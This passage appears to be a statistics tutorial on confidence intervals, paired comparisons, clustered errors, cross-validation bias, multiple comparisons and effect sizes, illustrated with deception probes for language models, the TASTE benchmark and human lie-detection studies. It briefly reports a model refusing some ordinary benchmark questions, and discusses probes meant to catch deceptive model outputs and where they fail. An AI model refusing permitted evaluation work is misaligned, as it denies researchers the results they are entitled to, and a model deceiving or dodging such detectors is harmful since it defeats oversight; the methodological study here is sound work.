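About 95% of the variance comes from the 100 deceptive transcripts. A test set split evenly between the classes would give the same precision with about 380 items (in general, 4n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋)). Applying the accuracy formula to all 2,000 transcripts would give an error bar less than half as wide as it should be.

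Collecting more honest transcripts would therefore barely help. Another 1,900 would reduce the standard error from 2.53 points to 2.50, whereas another 100 deceptive ones would reduce it to 1.8. In the power table, this set is equivalent to 380 items, so a detector with a true balanced accuracy of 57% would fail to reach significance in a two-sided test about one time in five.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

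A margin over a baseline needs its own error bar. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard approach for paired results, which is to take the difference on each item and treat those differences as a single sample. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is not a substitute, because two classifiers tested on the same items tend to get the same ones right, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

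When two classifiers are tested on the same n items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If the first alone is right on b items and the second alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

In the invented set, suppose the word-count classifier catches 54 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and, like detector A, flags 44% of the honest ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 55%. Suppose also that detector A catches 17 deceptive transcripts that the word-count classifier misses, and the word-count classifier catches 13 that detector A misses. The difference in true positive rate is then 4 points, with a standard error of 5.5. If the two classifiers also disagree on 600 honest transcripts and each is right on half of them, the difference in false positive rate is zero, with a standard error of 1.3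 points. Combining the two differences as before, detector A's balanced accuracy is 2 points higher, with a standard error of 2.8, so the interval runs from −3.5 to 7.5.

Detector A is thus clearly better than guessing, but not clearly better than counting words. Treating the results as coming from separate test sets would have given a standard error of 3.6 points. Pairing them gives a smaller error, but one still too large to tell whether Detector A beats counting words.

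### TASTE: 92 pairs of research proposals

TASTE, the benchmark of paired safety research proposals, is small because good labels were hard to get. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

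Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for revised judgments that researchers reported strong confidence in, but stayed near chance for less confident ones. The benchmark therefore keeps only the confident judgments, and only pairs that a single researcher scored at least 2 points apart.

A model gives a probability that the researcher preferred the first proposal in a pair. Baig and colleagues average its answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the research question. The model gets full credit for a pair if the average favours the researcher's choice, and half credit if it is exactly 50%.

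If Claude Fable 5's 60% score comes from 55 correct pairs, the Wilson interval is 49.6% to 69.2%, which just includes chance. The paper also splits the pairs into four groups by whether other researchers agreed with the label, and Fable 5's scores on those groups add up to 55.5 correct pairs. With that total, the interval is 50.1% to 69.7%, which just excludes chance.

No result should depend on only half of a pair. Fable 5 also refused questions in 9 of the 184 combinations of pair and question format. The researchers filled these gaps with its answer to the same pair in the other order, its answer at a lower reasoning setting, or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was also the highest scorer of 19 models, which makes its score look better than it would have in a test of one model.

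Ninety-two pairs are too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score significantly above chance on a two-sided test slightly less than half the time, and reaching 80% power would require about 194 pairs.

Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, a net gain of about 11.5 pairs. Whether that is more than noise depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, in either direction. If 30 changed, the gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and if 45 changed, it is 1.7. Fable 5's score rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time. This is some further evidence that the gain is real, though it comes from the same pairs.

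The experts' 77% needs an error bar as well. Baig and colleagues estimated it by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeller. Excluding seven ties leaves 85 pairs, which gives an interval of about 67% to 85%. Their summary also gives a stricter estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. If all the pairs were independent, the 17-point gap between experts and Fable 5 would have a standard error of about 7 points, and we could be fairly confident that the experts were better.

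### Pairs that share a proposal

The pairs are not independent, however, because they come from only 50 proposals. Four of those proposals appear in ten pairs each, so they account for 40 of the 92 pairs. A model that misjudges one of the four can get up to ten pairs wrong at once, but the binomial formula assumes that those errors are independent.

Claude Haiku 4.5's scores suggest that the overlap matters. It got 56% overall but only 40% on the 52 pairs without the four frequent proposals. That implies about 76% on the other 40 pairs, which could have come from a few opinions about those proposals that happened to be right.

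To estimate how much wider the interval should be, suppose that a model's successes on any two pairs that share one of the four proposals have a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative value), and ignore all other overlaps. The variance of the number right then grows from 92 × p(1 − p) to 164 × p(1 − p), so the 92 pairs are equivalent to about 52 independent ones. Fable 5's interval widens to roughly 47% to 74%.

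With the individual answers, we could estimate the correlation from the data. Miller, in a 2024 paper on error bars for language model evaluations, recommended clustered standard errors for cases such as several reading questions about the same passage. Write y for the 1 or 0 on each item and ȳ for the average. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula as

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster

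When a model tends to get the items in a cluster right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. In TASTE, each comparison involves two proposals and so belongs to two clusters. The sum should therefore run instead over every pair of comparisons that share a proposal.

Resampling by proposal is another option:

1. Draw 50 proposals at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
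2. Weight each comparison by the number of times its first proposal came up multiplied by the number of times its second did.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy with these weights.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, which is Bowyer and colleagues' main objection to Miller's advice. They simulated clustered questions and found that in small evaluations, normal intervals missed the true accuracy too often, with or without the correction. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy and estimates both the overall accuracy and how much the clusters vary around it. Their objection applies to TASTE, where four proposals dominate 40 of the pairs. The correction is still better than ignoring the overlap, but its interval may be too narrow.

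A simple check is to drop every pair that contains one of the four frequent proposals. On the 52 pairs that remain, Fable 5 scored 62% and the experts about 70%. The gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 9, so these pairs alone don't show that experts are better than the model. The full set is still evidence that they are, but weaker evidence than the scores of 77% and 60% imply. The experts' 77% also depends on which pairs the researchers kept when they limited each proposal to ten appearances. Choosing those pairs at random could have given anything from 70% to 82%.

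One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score partly measures how well it predicts that person's taste. Resampling proposals can't measure how much the scores would change with a different group of researchers.

### Scores below chance

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score on TASTE, 41%. A guesser does that badly on 92 pairs about 6% of the time, and the lowest of 19 scores will usually look bad, so the 41% could easily be noise. A two-sided test would require 36 or fewer right, or 39%, before it counted a single model as worse than guessing. (A one-sided test for beating chance can't detect such a result at all, so it's best to choose the two-sided test in advance if a reversed result would be of interest.)

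On the 52 pairs without the frequent proposals, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 14 right (27%), and Claude Opus 4.6 got 29%. A random guesser would get 14 or fewer right less than once in 1,000 attempts, and the lowest of 19 guessers would do so less than 2% of the time. These pairs still share some proposals, so the true odds are less extreme, but the result is hard to attribute to noise.

A score far below 50% means that the answers tend to be the opposite of the researchers' preferences, so they still contain information about those preferences. Picking the option that Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected in each of those 52 pairs would have matched the researchers' choice 73% of the time.

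Baig and colleagues found a bias that could produce such reversals. The instructions told researchers to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the research question. The models were given the same instructions but often favored the proposal that better answered the question, especially when both proposals addressed the same one. On the 18 such pairs, 16 of the 19 models scored 36% or less with the question shown, and Fable 5 scored 31%.

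Those 16 low scores aren't independent evidence, because all the models judged the same 18 pairs and may share the same habits. An experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points on these pairs and stayed the same on the others. Fable 5's accuracy on these pairs rose from 31% to 47%, which is about chance. The bias therefore probably explains part of the below-chance results, but hiding the question did not show that the models could predict the researchers' choices on these pairs.

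## Variation from training, cross-validation and picking the best result

The error bars so far leave out the variation that comes from training. A different random seed or a slightly different training set would have produced a different detector. *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) distinguishes the error of one trained classifier from the average error of the classifiers that a method would produce from different training sets. A company deciding whether to deploy detector A needs only the first, but a researcher who claims that probes can detect deception needs the average and so has to account for variation from training.

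Suppose detector A is a probe, and we retrain it with four other random seeds, which determine things like the initial weights and the order of the training items. On the invented test set, the five versions have balanced accuracies of 57%, 53%, 60%, 55% and 60%, with a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

It's tempting to divide 3.1 by √5 and report a standard error of 1.4 points. But all five versions faced the same 100 deceptive transcripts, and an unlucky draw of transcripts would shift all five scores together. The test set's own standard error of 2.5 points doesn't shrink with more seeds. The method's average therefore has a standard error of √(2.5² + 3.1²/5), or 2.9 points. For a single new version it is √(2.5² + 3.1²), or 4.0 points. (Both figures are slightly too high, since some of the disagreement between versions is also noise from the test items.)

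### Seeds, splits, prompts, layers and datasets

The random seed is the easiest thing to vary, but other choices often matter more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it short factual statements as if they were its own answers. They trained each probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They varied the wording of the two instructions, the set of facts, the layer of the network, and the tokens whose activations they averaged. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUC was associated with each choice, and repeated the experiment on a larger model.

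| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

A paper that trained such a probe with ten seeds and one pair of prompts would therefore show very little of the variation. The shares depend, however, on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma they compared only three layers, all from the middle of the network or later, and the choice of layer would probably have mattered more if they had included the earliest ones.

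| Source of variation | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Random seed | The score for each seed, or the mean and standard deviation, with the test set's error added |
| Data split | The scores over several splits, with a method that allows for their overlap |
| Prompt | The score for every prompt tried, and which data decided the final choice |
| Layer | The score at every layer, not only the best |
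| Dataset | A separate score for each dataset beside the average |

### Cross-validation

Researchers with little data often can't spare a separate test set, so they use every item for both training and testing:

1. Divide the n items at random into K groups, called folds, of equal size. Ten is a common choice.
2. Set one fold aside and train the classifier on the others.
3. Test it on the fold set aside.
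4. Repeat until every fold has served as the test fold once.
5. Average the results over all n items.

With one item per fold, this is leave-one-out cross-validation.

The usual standard error treats the n results as independent, which they aren't. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their items, so one odd item can affect nearly all the classifiers. Each item also helps to train the nine classifiers that face the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet show that the variance of the average has three parts. Write σ² for the variance of a single item's result, ω for the covariance between two items in the same fold, γ for the covariance between two items in different folds, and m for the number of items per fold. Then

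variance = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) × ω + ((n − m)/n) × γ

The usual formula for the variance of the accuracy keeps only σ²/n and drops the covariance terms. Their sum can be large even if the correlations are tiny, because each item is correlated with all n − 1 others. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% and a correlation of just 0.01 between any two results, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises from 5 to 7 percentage points.

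Flint and colleagues measured how much the choice of test set and the choice of training set each contributed to the variation in accuracy in their depression data. When they varied only which 20 people were in the test set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points. When they varied only the 20 people used for training, and tested on 300 others, it was 7 points. Leave-one-out cross-validation on 20 people gave a standard deviation of 15 points, with accuracies from 10% to 95%. That is somewhat more than the roughly 12 points that independent contributions of 10 and 7 would produce.

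We can't estimate the correlation between fold scores from the results of one cross-validation. If the scores all rise or fall together, they stay close to each other, so a high correlation looks like a low variance. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based only on these results gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every data distribution.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated 90 items with 1,000 features, only four of which were informative. The usual intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. To correct this, the paper proposes running a full cross-validation on the data outside one fold, comparing its estimate with the error on that fold, and repeating this many times to see how far off the estimates tend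 to be. It also proves that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error across training sets better than it estimates the error of the fitted model. So it suits a claim about a method better than a claim about a specific detector about to be deployed.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from high-impact journals and found that 204 of them (97%) compared models with tests that wrongly treat cross-validation folds as independent. In their simulations, when the models did not differ, such tests still found a difference 19% of the time on average, instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds makes this worse. Each repeat adds more scores from the same items, so the calculated standard error keeps shrinking and the false positive rate approaches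 100%. Zeng and colleagues propose repeatedly splitting the data in half to get pairs of independent results, which they use to estimate both the variance and the correlation.

### How a useless rule can score 0%

Cross-validation can also push a score below chance. For example, with 10 deceptive and 10 honest transcripts, a rule that always predicts the more common class in its training set gets all 20 wrong under leave-one-out cross-validation. When we leave out a deceptive transcript, the training set has 9 deceptive and 10 honest ones, so the rule predicts "honest", and the reverse happens when we leave out an honest one. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) credits this example to Ron Kohavi, who described it in 1995.

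Real classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. Leaving out a positive slightly lowers the share of positives in the training set, and a classifier that has found little signal in the features will predict close to that share. It therefore gives held-out positives slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. The shift is only about 1/n, but it can still lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested several classifiers on random data, where the AUC should average 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbor classifier, whose predictions stay less close to the average label, got 0.48.

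Giving every fold exactly the same class shares solves this. That is impossible with leave-one-out, so Austin and colleagues also remove a random training item from the class opposite to that of the left-out item. In the example above, the majority rule would then train on 9 items of each class and have no majority to predict. This correction raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 public datasets. The gains were smallest where the classifier already worked well, so the bias most affects results that are close to chance.

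Below-chance scores can occur even with balanced folds. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) found that when samples and effects are small, the distribution of cross-validated accuracies is skewed, with some far below chance and the most common value above it. Several results slightly over 50% are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

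Etzel (2016), in a blog post on the paper, illustrates the cause with two classes of 12 items each, whose averages differ very little. In three-fold cross-validation, the difference between the classes in the full sample is two thirds of the difference in the training set plus one third of the difference in the test fold. If the full difference is near zero, the training and test differences must have opposite signs. The classifier then learns that class 1 has the higher values when class 2 has the higher values in the test fold. In one of Etzel's folds, it classified 1 of 8 items correctly.

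Etzel treats scores well below chance as a sign of low power or of a mistake in the analysis, such as swapped labels, and advises against interpreting them. This advice is sound for cross-validation within one dataset. It applies less to an already trained classifier tested on a new kind of data, because the classifier may have learned a real pattern that predicts the wrong class in the new data.

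### The permutation test

Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend judging such scores by a permutation test, which measures what the whole procedure produces when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the full analysis with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items, within the right groups.
3. Run the full analysis again on the shuffled labels, including any selection of features, layers or settings.
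4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 24 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, p is 25/1,000, or 0.025. Adding 1 to both counts includes the true labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the items, so every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. A low p-value is evidence only against this hypothesis, so the test can't replace a blind baseline.

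A finished detector doesn't need retraining, so shuffling the test labels is enough. For detector A, this gives about the same p-value as the earlier comparison with random flagging.

The right groups depend on where the items came from. Suppose the 2,000 transcripts were 200 scenarios with ten rewordings each. If all ten versions of a scenario have the same label, we should move their labels as a block. If each scenario has honest and deceptive versions, we should shuffle within the scenario. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, showed that classifiers exploit such groupings, for instance several recordings from one person, and can beat 50% even when the two classes don't differ at all. Shuffling in blocks kept false positives at the intended rate. (Versions of one scenario should also stay in the same fold,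 or the classifier can recognize a scenario from its training set.)

Step 3 matters because tuning can inflate a score. If we try 50 settings and keep the one with the best cross-validated accuracy, that accuracy is partly luck. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) tested this on pure noise. Accuracy stayed at chance at every sample size with a separate test set or with nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings by a further cross-validation inside each training set. It rose above chance only when data used for testing had also influenced the training. Small samples alone didn't inflate the scores, although some earlier researchers had blamed such inflation on small samples approximating randomness poorly.

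The test works with any score, and accuracy is often a weak choice. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) found in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences between groups that an ordinary statistical test would detect. For detecting whether there is any signal, AUC usually discards less information than accuracy, which ignores how far each item is from the threshold.

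### Picking the best of many

A model that guesses on TASTE's 92 pairs has a 3.8% chance of getting 55 or more right, a score of about 60%. If 19 models guess independently, the chance that at least one of them scores that high is 1 − (1 − 0.038)¹⁹, or about 52%. A best score of 60% from 19 models is about what guessing would produce, although the same score from a single model chosen in advance would be fairly good evidence that it does better than chance.

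Models often make the same choices, which lowers this figure. If all 19 gave identical answers, they would count as one attempt, and the chance would be 3.8%. If the scores of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 28%.

The cleanest remedy is to pick the winner on one set of items and test it on another. If no fresh items are available, a simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of attempts. A one-sided 5% test for 19 models then requires 60 right out of 92 instead of 55. This correction is valid however correlated the models' results are, but it is too strict when the models are alike. A permutation test can account for the correlation by repeatedly shuffling the labels, recording the highest score among the 19 models each time, and counting how often that score equals or exceeds the real winner's.

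Both corrections require a count of every attempt, including prompts and layers the researcher tried and dropped. If the researcher reports every attempt, readers can make the correction themselves.

In the deception probe experiments, the size of the gain depended heavily on how the probe was selected. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues chose one probe using separate validation data, the average was 0.032 higher than with the standard pair. When they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, it was 0.108 higher. They present the larger gain as a ceiling, and it includes both luck and the benefit of matching a probe to a type of deception.

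To check for luck, they split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of 16 probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The winner came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so some probes do suit some datasets. The winner's AUC on the half used to pick it will still be too high on average, and a fair estimate of the gain would use the other half. The 16 probes also amount to fewer than 16 independent attempts, because six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores with correlations of about 0.85.

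### A small effect everywhere or a large one in a few places

The standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten datasets, so its average of 0.689 doesn't describe how well it works on any particular kind of deception.

Brain researchers face this problem when they train a separate classifier for each person. The average accuracy is 55% if everyone's true accuracy is 55%, but also if 4 people in 20 have a true accuracy of 75% and the others are at 50%. Researchers usually run a t-test on whether the average exceeds 50%, and conclude from a significant result that the effect is typical of people in general.

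Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. A person's measured accuracy can fall below 50% by bad luck, but their true accuracy can't, because a brain signal can't contain less than no information about what the person is seeing. If nobody's true accuracy is below 50%, the average can equal 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is exactly 50%. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that some people have an effect.

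They propose estimating the share of people who have it (they call this share the prevalence of the effect, which has nothing to do with the share of positives in a test set). One method looks at the lowest score in the group. Suppose a share g of people have the effect, and someone without it has a probability q of reaching the lowest score observed. Even if everyone with the effect always reached that score, the chance that all N people do so is at most

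(g + (1 − g) × q)^N

Say 20 people each have 100 test items, and the lowest score is 52%. Someone without the effect gets 52 or more right with probability 0.38. The expression is below 5% for any g up to about 77%, so we can conclude more than about three quarters of people have the effect. If the lowest score were 45%, we could conclude much less.

The argument assumes that training and testing use the same conditions. Allefeld and colleagues note that a classifier trained on one contrast and tested on another can have a true accuracy below chance. This may explain the AUC of 0.374, which came from MASK, a set of situations that pressure a model to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and the standard probe flags its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for, which would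 make truthful answers look deceptive when the role calls for lying.

### External validation: reading pain from brain waves

A final check is to collect new data after the classifier is finished. Researchers at the University of Liverpool did this twice for classifiers that try to tell whether someone is looking at a picture of pain from brain waves recorded on the scalp (EEG). In Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023), *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, people only watched the pictures, and the pain classifiers failed both on 51 new people and on 25 who came back for a second session.

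*Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (Mari, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more engaging task would help. Sixty-two people each saw 112 pictures three times, and after each picture they had to say whether it showed pain. Half the pictures were faces and half were scenes, such as a knife close to a finger. The researchers trained three classifiers and used cross-validated accuracy to choose up to 100 features and the settings for each. At least six weeks later, 27 of the participants returned and saw the same pictures again.

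| Task | Cross-validation | Second session | AUC, second session | People above their own 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces or scenes | 77.9% | 66.1% | 0.742 | 24 of 27 |
| Pain or neutral, scenes | 61.2% | 50.3% | 0.554 | 2 of 27 |
| Pain or neutral, faces | 66.6% | 52.8% | 0.551 | 3 of 27 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on all three tasks. The classifier for faces and scenes stayed well above chance, but the other two ended up at or barely above it. Some of the fall probably comes from selection, since the cross-validated scores were the best of a great many combinations of features and settings. None of it can come from new people or new pictures, because none were used.

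The paper concludes that the pain classifiers did not exceed chance, but the "chance level" in its group tests is about 56% to 57%, the accuracy one person's results would need to be significant. An average over 27 people can be well below that and still reliably above 50%. Going by the published standard deviations, the average accuracy for faces is 2.8 points above 50%, with a standard error of 0.8. The two AUCs are each about four standard errors or more above 0.5. The accuracies look worse than the AUCs because the thresholds were badly off in the second session, where the classifier for scenes labelled 87% of the painful pictures as painful, but also nearly as many of the neutral ones.

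The second session contains some evidence of a weak signal. It is far too weak to tell what someone is looking at on a single trial, and it may not reflect pain, since a classifier could have learned responses to other features of the same pictures. The signal also doesn't seem to come from a few unusual people. For faces, individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce with about 127 trials per person. Three of the 27 people scored above the threshold, which is close to what we'd expect whether nobody had an effect or everyone had a true accuracy of 53%.

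## Stating how large a small effect is

If everyone in the pain experiment had a true accuracy of 53%, a large enough study would establish this beyond reasonable doubt, but the classifier would still be wrong 47% of the time. A p-value doesn't separate the strength of the evidence from the size of the effect.

### Why a tiny effect can have a tiny p-value

A p-value is the probability that guessing would produce a result at least as far from chance as the observed one. On n items, half of them positive, an accuracy of a is 2(a − 0.5)√n standard errors away from 50%. The size of the effect is a − 0.5, but the number of standard errors also grows with √n. Any true accuracy other than exactly 50% will therefore become significant if the test is large enough. Here is what happens to a measured accuracy of 51%:

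| Test items | Standard errors above chance | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | less than 1 in a billion |

From the first row to the last, we become more certain that the classifier is slightly better than chance, but it does not perform any better.

### The distance between two sets of scores

Suppose a detector's scores for honest transcripts follow a bell curve, and its scores for deceptive ones follow another of the same width, a little higher up the scale. The effect size d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. (Psychologists call it Cohen's d or, in studies of perception, d′.)

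To convert d into an accuracy, choose units so that the honest scores have an average of 0, the deceptive scores have an average of d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With the threshold at t, the detector is right about a share Φ(t) of the honest transcripts and a share Φ(d − t) of the deceptive ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½(Φ(t) + Φ(d − t)). Raising the threshold slightly gains honest transcripts in proportion to the height of the honest curve at t, and loses deceptive ones in proportion to the height of the deceptive curve there. The best threshold is where the curves cross, at the midpoint t = d/2, which gives

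best balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

For the AUC, subtract the score of a random honest transcript from that of a random deceptive one. The difference has an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the probability that it is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

| Best balanced accuracy | d | AUC | Information per item | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.0003 bits | 1.08 |
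| 55% | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.007 bits | 1.49 |
| 57% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.014 bits | 1.76 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.029 bits | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.19 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.97 | 0.53 bits | 81 |

Near chance, the AUC is about 1.4 times as far from 0.5 as the balanced accuracy is. A classifier with an AUC of 0.57 may therefore be as good as one with a balanced accuracy of 55%.

The information column shows how many bits of uncertainty a detector's yes-or-no answer removes when the two classes are equally common. Before the answer, the uncertainty is one bit, because both classes are equally likely. After an answer that is right with probability a, it is H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), so the gain is 1 − H(a). Close to 50% accuracy, this is roughly 2.9(a − 0.5)², so halving the distance from chance leaves a quarter of the information. At 55% accuracy, about 140 answers add up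 to one bit.

Detector A's true positive rate of 58% and false positive rate of 44% give d = Φ⁻¹(0.58) − Φ⁻¹(0.44) ≈ 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The best balanced accuracy for this d is 57%, which detector A already has, so changing the threshold would not improve it. The earlier confidence interval of 52% to 62% corresponds to a d between 0.10 and 0.61. In the invented set, where 5% of transcripts are deceptive, our uncertainty about whether a transcript is deceptive is 0.286 bits before we consult the detector. The detector's answer removes 0.0027 bits, or just under 1% of that uncertainty.

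These conversions assume that the scores form two equally wide bell curves. A detector might instead recognise one unmistakable kind of lie, catch 10% of deceptive transcripts that way with no false alarms, and fail to distinguish the rest from honest ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 55%. A detector that did fit the bell curves and had the same best balanced accuracy would also flag 6% of honest transcripts when set to catch 10% of deceptive ones. A single d can't distinguish these two detectors, so it's worth plotting the scores before quoting one.

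### Odds ratios make weak classifiers look strong

Medical researchers often describe the same kind of result with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds of a flag in the two classes:

odds ratio = TPR/(1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)/FPR

Detector A's odds ratio is 1.38 × 1.27, or 1.76. It is therefore true that deception raises the odds of a flag by 76%, even though the detector's balanced accuracy is only 57%.

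Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, show how misleading the odds ratio can be. A yes-or-no marker with an odds ratio of 3 finds only 25% of cases if it flags 10% of healthy people, and it must flag nearly 60% of healthy people to find 80% of cases. Yet epidemiologists regard one type of oestrogen therapy as a strong risk factor for endometrial cancer because its odds ratio is about 3. Pepe and colleagues consider even an odds ratio of 16 per two standard deviations inadequate for a continuous marker. Such a marker misses over 40% of cases at a false positive rate of 10%. Its d is about 1.4, and its best balanced accuracy is 76%.

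Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), however, put the odds ratio forward in *The diagnostic odds ratio* as a single indicator of how well a test performs. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how common the positives are, but very different detectors can have the same odds ratio. A detector that flags 1.74% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones has the same odds ratio as detector A, and a balanced accuracy of 50.4%. Readers therefore need the two rates as well, and once they have those, the odds ratio adds little.

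### How well people detect lies

The best-measured small effect in this field is human lie detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people with no training or equipment each judged 16 short messages from strangers. Usually half of the messages were lies.

Bond and DePaulo found a weighted average accuracy of 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.3% to 53.6%. That is about 40 standard errors above 50%, so there is no real doubt that people do better than guessing. The effect is also small in most groups of judges. Of the 292 groups with a percentage score, fewer than one in seven averaged over 60%, and the best averaged 73%. After allowing for chance differences between groups, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

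Judges recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies. The 48% is still better than chance, because judges called a message a lie only about 43% of the time. Guessing at that rate would catch 43% of the lies and accept 57% of the truths, about 4 points below the judges' accuracy on each. Trusting people more shifts the threshold for calling a message a lie, which raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies. Across studies, the groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths.

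Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of messages that are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, a 2025 reanalysis of the same data, examines the effects of the usual even split between lies and truths. If lies were 10% of messages and the judges' accuracy rates for lies and for truths stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to 60%.

Bond and DePaulo therefore calculated d for each group from both rates. The average d was 0.24, which implies a maximum accuracy of about 54.8%. These groups achieved 54.5%. The odds ratio was 1.46.

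They also report a d of about 0.40, and point out that this is larger than some 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This d has a different denominator. It compares the judges' average success with the spread between judges, and each judge's result is an average over several messages, which cancels much of the noise. Papers often write "d" for both measures, but the 0.40 describes people in general, while the 0.24 describes how well a person can classify one message. Only the 0.24 can be converted into an accuracy with the formulas above.

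We cannot tell from either figure whether the judges are poor or the task is hard. *Why do lie-catchers fail*, a 2011 meta-analysis, tests whether people fail because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones. An effect size depends on both the judge and the set of messages, so it can change if we replace either.

### When groups differ but nobody can classify the items

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney reported in 2014 that people detect lies accurately without being aware of it. Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*. Participants had watched two videos of interrogations, and the suspect was lying in one of them. When asked directly who had lied, they were right 49.6% of the time. In a second task, they saw a suspect's picture too briefly to notice it, then sorted a word such as "honest"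 or "deceitful" as truth or lie. They answered 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the word matched the suspect, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Ten Brinke and her colleagues took this as evidence for their claim, and news reports advised people to trust their instincts.

If the unconscious judgments were accurate, it should be possible to tell from a reaction time whether the word and the suspect matched. Franz and von Luxburg tried three ways of setting a threshold for each participant:

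| Threshold | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The participant's median reaction time | 50.6% |
| Learned from half the trials and tested on the other half | 49.3% |
| The best one in hindsight, for the trials it was chosen on | 53.7% |

The last figure is the highest accuracy any threshold could reach on these data, and is about as good as ordinary human lie detection. Single reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so d is 4.4/146.5, or 0.03. The formula for the best accuracy gives Φ(0.015), or 50.6%, the same as the result for the median threshold.

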